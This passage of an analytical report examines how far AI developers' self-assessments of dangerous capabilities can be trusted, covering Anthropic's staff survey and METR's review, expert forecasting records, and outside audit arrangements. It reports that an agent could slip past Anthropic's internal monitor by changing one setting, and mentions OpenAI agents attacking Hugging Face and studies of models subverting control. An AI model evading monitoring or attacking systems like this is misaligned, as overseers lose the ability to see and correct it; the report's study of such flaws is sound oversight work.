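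The answers are too broad to show whether the label had an effect. If it lowered a respondent's estimate from 30% to 20%, she would have ticked the same box. Only people close to 50% could have changed their answer, and their opinions mattered most to the ruling.

### METR's verdict

METR (2026) agreed with the risk report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

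METR agreed because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in the key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating research in any dangerous field. Anthropic, which had the right to block METR's review, had also privately shown METR an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, though not enough without the outside evidence. The survey was therefore probably not Anthropic's best evidence.

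The months of public use came after the determination, so they can't justify it. An aggregator who keeps a record of Anthropic's threshold determinations should count this one as correct, but she learns little about the method from it, because a company that called every model safe would also have been right about Opus 4.6.

METR graded each problem by how far it affected the argument. It called none of them critical.

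| Feature of the survey | METR's grade | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything below 50% | Significant | Hides whether staff thought the chance was tiny or nearly even |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant | Adds an error that many respondents may share |
| One missing answer counted as a no | Significant | Could hide one yes |
| Follow-up only with dissenters | Minor | The number of yeses can only fall |
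| Title, opening line and label | Minor | May lower the answers |
| Only sixteen respondents | Minor | Leaves a wide margin of error |

METR gave the lower grade of concern to the survey's wording and the follow-up, the two features that would most interest someone looking for a motive. It was more worried about problems that could arise even in a company with nothing to gain.

METR also thought the survey question was too narrow. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously, yet all sixteen employees could truthfully say that the model had not replaced a researcher. Anthropic's report also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields. METR considered this likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

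### People who misjudge AI without a motive

METR had its own reason to doubt that staff can answer such questions accurately. In 2025 its researchers Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one.

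The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and they believed it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

Nothing suggests that these programmers gained from overstating the tools' benefits. People can therefore be badly wrong about AI's effect on their own work even when they report it honestly.

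The programmers in the trial also erred in the opposite direction to Anthropic's interest, by overrating AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, they would have overstated Opus 4.6's abilities, and a "no" from them would be more convincing. The trial is therefore a reason to give the survey little weight, but not evidence that the survey understated the model's abilities.

However, the programmers judged work they had just done, while Anthropic asked its staff to predict what better tooling could achieve in three months. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions about models that people had not used for long. Staff could easily guess too low. On one of Anthropic's tests, experimental tooling had more than doubled the model's best result, which someone who had used only the standard tools might not have expected.

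METR's later work makes the 2025 result harder to apply to newer models. In a second experiment, reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thought the true benefit was likely to be larger. Opinions like those that were wrong in 2025 might be nearly right about the newer tools.

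The company could measure the effect of its survey's wording by giving a randomly chosen half of the staff a neutral version. Both halves would contain equally good judges of AI, so any difference beyond chance would come from the wording. Sixteen people are far too few for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yes answers from 30% to 15%, the company would need about 120 people in each half. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026) mentions a METR survey of 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work, so surveys of that size are feasible, at least across several organisations.

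### Later rulings

Anthropic surveyed its staff again about Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that followed in spring 2026. One of eighteen respondents thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic published that answer.

Two of sixteen people had at first said the same about Opus 4.6. The share saying that AI could already do the job fell from 13% to 6%, although the newer model was better. The difference is probably due to chance because so few people were surveyed, but a survey is a poor warning if this share can fall when models improve.

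By then the survey question no longer matched the danger level. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's safety policy had two tests for that level, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment. A model would reach it if the model could replace a whole set of researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Replacing one entry-level researcher falls well short of the first test, so even a unanimous yes would not have settled whether the model had reached the level. The second test covers the danger that METR thought the February argument had missed.

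Anthropic was less confident in its safety determination for Mythos Preview than in any earlier one. The model beat the best human results on all the automated research tasks, so those tests again provided little evidence. The staff survey was one of several kinds of evidence.

Staff productivity estimates don't directly measure the pace of progress either. Anthropic estimated that making each person about four times as productive would less than double the pace of progress, because extra work brings diminishing returns. For instance, if the pace rose with the 0.4 power of the staff's output, four times the output would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. An aggregator who treated a fourfold productivity gain as a fourfold acceleration would greatly overestimate the acceleration, even if the staff had estimated their own productivity perfectly.

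In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview, so any mistake in the earlier determination about Mythos Preview would carry over to the new one.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Webull (2026) reported that Anthropic had less confidence in this assessment than before and rated the risk from automated research as low, up from "very low" in February.

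By September, when Anthropic made its determination on Opus 5.5, the argument depended on the company's internal measures of the pace of development. Staff opinion would have been a poor guide to that pace, because the productivity gain staff reported in October's informal polls was about seven times the acceleration that METR's estimate implied.

### The survey METR recommends

METR would keep Anthropic's staff surveys but let respondents either choose an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%, or write in any percentage. An aggregator could then see whether the staff agree that the chance is tiny or whether a few think it is substantial. Suppose that twelve people say 1% and four say 40%. All sixteen would have ticked the same box on the February form, but with the percentages the aggregator can see that the median is 1% and the mean is about 11%, which is a reason to find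 out what the four know.

The wording should be neutral and should not hint that the company expects to rule the danger level out. METR also wants more respondents and a better description of what access they had to the model and for how long. Anthropic says the February answers were based partly on use of earlier versions of the model, so readers need to know how many respondents had tried the version it was about to release.

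Its recommendations don't include questioning people on both sides again, but a company that follows up at all could do this with little extra effort. It could also publish the answers from before and after the follow-up, as the Opus 4.6 system card partly did.

METR also suggests that Anthropic report figures that don't depend on anyone's impression of the model, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power and how much it spends on the various inputs to its research. These might show AI speeding up research before any employee would say a model could replace a colleague.

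## Whether insiders forecast AI progress better than outsiders

Anthropic's staff knew Opus 4.6 better than almost anyone outside the company, yet METR doubted that they could judge its effect on their own work. Another way to test whether inside knowledge helps is to score forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The main studies don't publish separate scores for developers' own staff, so the best available comparison is between AI experts and superforecasters, who come closest to having no stake in the answer.

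### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

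Both groups expected too little of AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems in fact achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
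| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results had been independent, the combined probability of all four would have been about 65 times higher under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But better language models probably contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one success for the experts than to four.

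The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did on AI, where that made them more accurate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

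Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. Neither rule requires knowledge of the subject, though many of the questions favored such rules by asking about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

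### The panel's forecasts for 2026

The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Its 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer a new set of questions roughly every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Experts get about $167 a survey, and accurate forecasts can win prizes based on proper scoring rules.

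In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score any model would reach on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

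The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. The set had only 15, as a reader commented on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' 14% amounts to about two. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from 12% to 62%. However, the question asked for the highest score of any model, so a high score counted even if it came from luck, and a careful forecaster would have allowed for that.

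An OpenAI employee who had tried GPT-5.2 before its release would probably have forecast more than 14%. But only 20 of the 339 experts worked at the five leading AI companies that Murphy and colleagues list, which include OpenAI, so whatever those 20 knew had little effect on the median.

The panel's newer forecasts may also be too low. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the best model completes 80% of the time. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median therefore allowed for about 10% growth in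 the rest of the year, although the record had doubled since the survey opened. Many of them had presumably answered before they could see the new result.

By then the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. They expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they also raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 twice as much as the experts did, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 points to 0.17 on a ten-point scale. Perhaps the experts had known something that has since become common knowledge, but nobody can yet say whether either group is right about 2040.

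### A survey that came close

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The respondents' median forecasts were much more accurate than the panel's on most benchmarks.

| Question | Value during the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
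| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were not neutral. Nearly three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would cause something as bad as human extinction. A belief in rapid progress isn't a financial stake, but it can bias a whole panel just as much. Expecting rapid progress happened to suit the benchmarks in 2025, but it doesn't always. For the same FrontierMath result, the 15 forecasters in Metaculus'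 *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, which was 25 points too high.

The Cybench miss is a reason for caution when adjusting forecasts for a source's motives. Many respondents reasoned that developers would avoid reporting a high score on a hacking test because it would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this reluctance, though it had only a few dozen written explanations to go by. If it is right, the respondents overcorrected for the bias and made their forecasts worse.

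They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier loss is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A company can also change the result of a question about its self-assessment, or leave the question without one. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category from its safety policy in April 2025.

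Insiders had the most to offer on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, as the companies must have known. If the median forecaster had applied the same growth to the correct starting figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, and about 40% of the error would have disappeared. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents were extending a trend of twofold or threefold growth.

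### Industry staff and other experts

If a stake in AI biased people's forecasts, industry staff should forecast differently from other experts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on 68 forecasts with a clear link to AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. They conclude that the four groups expect much the same future, which casts doubt on the common idea that AI companies' employees are unusually optimistic.

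That is weak evidence about the leading developers, though. Only about a quarter of the industry group worked at one of the five companies. If Murphy and colleagues had compared those 20 people directly with the 263 experts outside industry, they would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.65 standard deviations. Staff of the top AI labs were also less willing to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. Giving the 8% more weight hardly changed the panel's results, but it can't show what the people who declined think.

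Executives' public statements are much bolder than the panel's median forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In August Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with a post claiming that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert on the panel expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow 2% by then.

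People in the industry may say one thing to the public and another in a survey, since their incentives differ. One industry panellist among hundreds can hardly move the median, so she gains almost nothing by shading her forecast, and even a small accuracy prize gives her a reason to report what she believes. An executive making public forecasts is speaking to investors, recruits and lawmakers, and his pay doesn't depend on how accurate those forecasts are.

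But the executives may be sincere. People who expect the most from AI are more likely to found AI companies, and executives see unreleased models that most industry panellists don't. The two groups also answered different questions. A better test would ask the executives and staff of a single company the panel's questions, anonymously and with a reward for accuracy. If the executives gave the same forecasts anonymously as they do in public, deliberate shading of their public forecasts would be a poor explanation for the difference between the groups.

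### Executives' predictions that have come due

Most of the executives' boldest predictions run to 2027 or later. Three had earlier deadlines.

| Prediction | Deadline | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024: AI "increasingly" likely to surpass any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Missed, on most experts' view | None agreed; the panel's later answers are indirect evidence |
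| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2025: "close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics | About July 2026 | No official ruling possible yet | Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI to do 90% of coding within six months | September 2025 | Probably missed | One unnamed panellist |

Musk called it only increasingly likely, so he was not necessarily wrong if it did not happen. The spring 2026 survey suggests that most experts thought it had not. They gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Their definition is demanding, because the system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but an AI more intelligent than any single human ought to meet it.

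The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize, so it couldn't confirm a proof from the first half of 2026 until 2028. Murphy and colleagues found that panellists who thought AI was likely to solve one of the problems often cited Hassabis's remark as evidence already, while a sceptic dismissed "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". A panel of outsiders is therefore not fully independent of the executives, since some members use the executives' claims in their own forecasts.

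The panellist who graded Amodei's prediction called it "a fantastic dud" but gave no measurement, and recalled it as a claim about all coding in the United States. The panel's first three surveys began in June 2025, so the panellist may have written this verdict before the six months were up. A fair grade would also need agreement on whose code counts, since AI could write 90% of one company's code and far less of the country's. The verdict on OpenAI's research intern was clearer, but it came from OpenAI itself.

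Even if these predictions could be graded firmly, the grades would be weak evidence of how accurate executives usually are. Murphy and colleagues quoted the predictions because they were aggressive, and journalists remember them for the same reason. Suppose an executive makes 30 dull predictions, of which 80% come true, and ten startling ones, of which 20% do. She is right 26 times out of 40, or 65% of the time, but someone who remembers only the startling predictions will put her accuracy at 20%. Her company's press office may choose a different set. To grade her fairly, someone would have to list every dated prediction she made over a fixed period before checking how any of them turned out.

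### A forecast of a vote

Murphy and colleagues misread their survey's question when they first reported one of the panel's best-known results, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose this description over a "slow" and a "moderate" one.

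The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average forecast of the vote is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%

which is close to the published figure and more than twice her own probability. Another expert might give the same answer because she is certain that 22.5% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" whatever happens.

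Experts can also underestimate how likely their peers think a development is. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), AI research and policy experts estimated how likely digital minds were by 2040 and then guessed their group's median answer. The guesses averaged 32%, 18 points below the actual median of 50%.

After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The paper now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Some respondents probably misread the question too, and rewording the paper can't correct their answers.

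The institute had a good reason for asking about a vote. Votes can be counted, but people may never agree on whether progress was rapid, which would leave no outcome to score forecasts against. A survey could ask experts for both a forecast of the vote and their own probability that progress will be rapid, then score only the forecast and treat the probability as an honest but unrewarded opinion.

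### Why the midpoint is a poor compromise

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the institutions making forecasts be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Full independence is hard to achieve. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report itself, although people directed and checked the work.

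Having no stake in the answer did not make forecasters accurate. The superforecasters had the least to gain from AI's success, and they gave the lowest probabilities to the results AI went on to achieve. Despite their independence, they didn't know what developers were about to release, and they expected too little change.

Executives' forecasts appear to be too high and panels' too low, but the midpoint would be right only if the two errors were equally large, and nothing in the record suggests that they are. On the coding benchmark, the panel forecast 14% and the result was 33%. If an executive had forecast 100%, the midpoint would have been 57%, further from the result than the panel's forecast. The panel's known errors also concern test scores a year or so ahead, while the executives' boldest claims concern general ability and jobs, often under looser definitions, so the size of one error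 is a poor guide to the size of the other. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks.

Averaging the two dates would also reward exaggeration, as any simple mean does. For every two years earlier an executive made her own forecast, the combined forecast would move one year earlier.

The trend is a better starting point than the midpoint. Extrapolating it did well in the tournament, and Epoch AI attributes the Cybench miss partly to respondents who ignored it. Extrapolation fails when growth speeds up, as it did for revenue, and insiders can help most in those cases. As in the project manager example, an aggregator can ask them for evidence, such as this month's revenue or an unreleased model's test score, and make her own forecast.

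## Whether outside review removes the bias

Developers rarely show an aggregator the test scores of an unreleased model, but they sometimes show them to outside reviewers, who examine the developer's self-assessment under a confidentiality agreement. If the reviewers agree that a model is below a danger level, the aggregator may have gained a second source, or she may just be hearing the developer's opinion again. Which of these is true depends on what the reviewers could see and were free to publish.

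### Three forms of review

In the simplest form of outside review, the reviewer assesses a case that the developer has written, as METR did with Anthropic's February risk report and its staff survey. Anthropic also wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It gave METR the unredacted text for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), so METR could comment on what the public version left out.

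METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommends that readers use its review of the earlier one. This is sensible because, if a developer corrects its report to satisfy the reviewer, someone who reads only the final version may mistake their agreement for two independent judgements.

In an independent assessment, the reviewer chooses the questions, whereas a reviewer of a written case still starts from the developer's questions and has to take many of its answers on trust. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their own use of AI and how they monitor it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, say that the answers included information missing from public documents. Asking four companies the same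 questions probably also makes it easier to notice when one of them avoids one. METR also tested state-of-the-art internal models.

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer with continuing access inside a developer. In a pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could lose that label by changing one software setting, and then work unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic had not known about the flaw, so a reviewer working from a written case would almost certainly have missed it.

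Working inside a company doesn't guarantee a thorough review. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned two days and got six, but they could not query the model involved and had too much material to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

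### How a veto distorts honest reviews

METR reviewed the February risk report under a confidentiality agreement and a general veto that let Anthropic stop publication for any reason. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR says it wants to end such vetoes.

A developer's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose reviewers write 100 reports on a developer, 60 favourable and 40 critical. If the developer blocks half of the critical ones, readers will see 60 favourable reports and 20 critical ones, and will think that 75% of reviews are favourable when the true share is 60%. More reviews would not correct this, because the developer would still block half of the critical ones.

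Suppose again that a model has a 30% chance of being over a danger threshold, and that an honest reviewer is right 80% of the time. A single favourable report lowers the chance to 10%. If readers know there was only one review, a veto doesn't change that estimate, because the developer would have published a favourable report anyway.

But the developer may have hired three reviewers and published only one favourable report. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, at least one will be favourable 49% of the time when the model is over the threshold and 99% of the time when it is below. Given a favourable report, the chance that the model is over the threshold is then 17%. Readers who knew that the other two reports were critical would put it at 63%.

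If readers know that a review took place, they can partly correct for a developer's veto over publication by treating a missing report as a bad sign, as they would a withheld test result. Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a developer could block the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. They warn, though, that the public may be reassured just because a review took place.

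A developer's veto can also affect the reviews it allows to be published, because a reviewer who wants a review to appear may soften it. METR's criticism of the February risk report is some evidence against this, since Anthropic allowed its publication. But METR also agreed with the report's conclusion, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have done with a review that called the model dangerous.

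Redaction rights can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face investigation except an agreed description of its scope and terms. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the report, although METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

In September, Dario Amodei proposed that developers should be able to redact information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, a security risk or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. But evidence that a model has nearly automated a company's research would be both commercially sensitive and unfavourable in a safety review. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep editorial control and to state whether any redaction affects their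 conclusions.

### From the September pledges to the November terms

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with desks, company laptops and about the same permissions as its own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too.

Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no pay that depended on their findings and no other significant business with the developer. They also asked each company to admit several evaluating organisations and let them say publicly where they disagreed.

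At the end of September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

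OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations that study AI models as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will publish its findings but will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

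Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI is the longest with a published length. Six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support them, so readers may have to trust Apollo's judgement without being able to check it.

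The sharpest dispute is about access to staff. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo's team may interview, and the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

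Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the same period, and two of them linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who have heard the allegation may be more careful about what they say.

Mother Jones concludes that the programme isn't independent. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a stake too, but many of the restrictions it lists come from the assessors' own announcements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that stronger pledge.

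OpenAI may also have had legal reasons for caution. California sued the company in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A court can order a company to hand over an outside investigator's report, as one did after a data breach at the bank Capital One. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to limit what evaluators see and write down, even if it believes its models are safe.

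The table compares the terms of five reviews.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February risk report | The report and some non-public material | Anthropic had a general veto and did not use it |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' answers to METR's questions and other non-public information | No company had to approve the report |
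| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Transcripts and other records, over six days on site | OpenAI could redact most non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | "Employee-like access" | METR is to publish its results |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and claims; approved staff | Apollo publishes its conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

### What the new audit laws require

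In July 2026, Illinois passed the strictest American AI audit law so far. From 2028, large developers of frontier AI will need an annual audit by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. However, each developer hires its own auditor, so it can presumably choose a different one the following year. The audit also checks compliance with the law, so an auditor could find that a developer had followed all its procedures even if the developer had misjudged a model's danger.

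California passed two laws in September. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois has created demand for audits and California has created a way to vet auditors, but developers in both states can still choose their own reviewers.

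Connecticut is running a pilot in which a company that passes a review can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This should persuade more companies to take part, but it also gives them more to gain from a lenient reviewer.

A yearly audit may be too slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, five or six models could appear between one audit and the next. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses.

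### Who should choose and pay the reviewer

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for reviews but not choose the reviewers. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would assign a qualified reviewer to each case, much as the reformers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. Reviewers would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. A reserve would pay for repeat reviews that neither the developers nor the original reviewers could block.

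Reviewers would also record their questions and methods before testing, and could report that they had too little evidence to decide. If they could only pass or fail a model, and failed it only on proof of danger, a developer could get a pass by withholding that proof. With "insufficient evidence" as a possible result, withholding information would not help the developer pass.

The plan depends on several institutions that don't exist yet. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers start hosting evaluators continuously now, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Continuous hosting avoids the risk that developers will invite evaluators when they expect good news. The evaluators may grow too friendly with the staff, so colleagues who don't work inside the company should check their findings. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that unresolved concerns go to the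 company's board or another oversight body.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company they are auditing tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a government-backed nonprofit to oversee the auditors.

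All these proposals need more reviewers than there are now, and the current pool overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that the two groups move in the same social circles and think alike about AI's dangers. Paying reviewers from a common fund would not change that. If both groups overlook the same danger, the reviewer will sincerely agree with the developer.

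An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for permission to come back next year. A compulsory review with an assigned reviewer would remove this pressure, but a voluntary one can't, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. Developers that agree then take on legal and reputational risks that the others avoid. This imbalance is the best argument for accepting weak terms at first.

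People who propose more auditing also have a stake in it. The 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues has co-authors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI later admitted. Kalkar and colleagues, who argue that reviews should cover ordinary uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, work in the evaluation field. Their arguments can be judged separately from their motives, but an aggregator should treat their estimates of how much auditing the world needs as carefully as a developer's estimates of its own safety.

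### How much an agreeing review is worth

Suppose a developer has ruled that its model is below a danger threshold, and a reviewer has agreed. The aggregator should estimate the probability, d, that the reviewer's report of agreement would not have appeared if the ruling had been false.

In the earlier example of the regulator, the developer says "below" about 850 of every 1,000 models, and 150 of these are in fact over the threshold. If the reviewer never objects to a true ruling, the chance that a model is over after both have said "below" is

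150(1 − d) / (150(1 − d) + 700)

This is 18% when d is zero, the same as without a review. It falls to 13% when d is 0.3, 8% when d is 0.6 and 2% when d is 0.9. A review on the developer's terms is therefore better than none, as long as the aggregator doesn't treat it as though d were 0.9.

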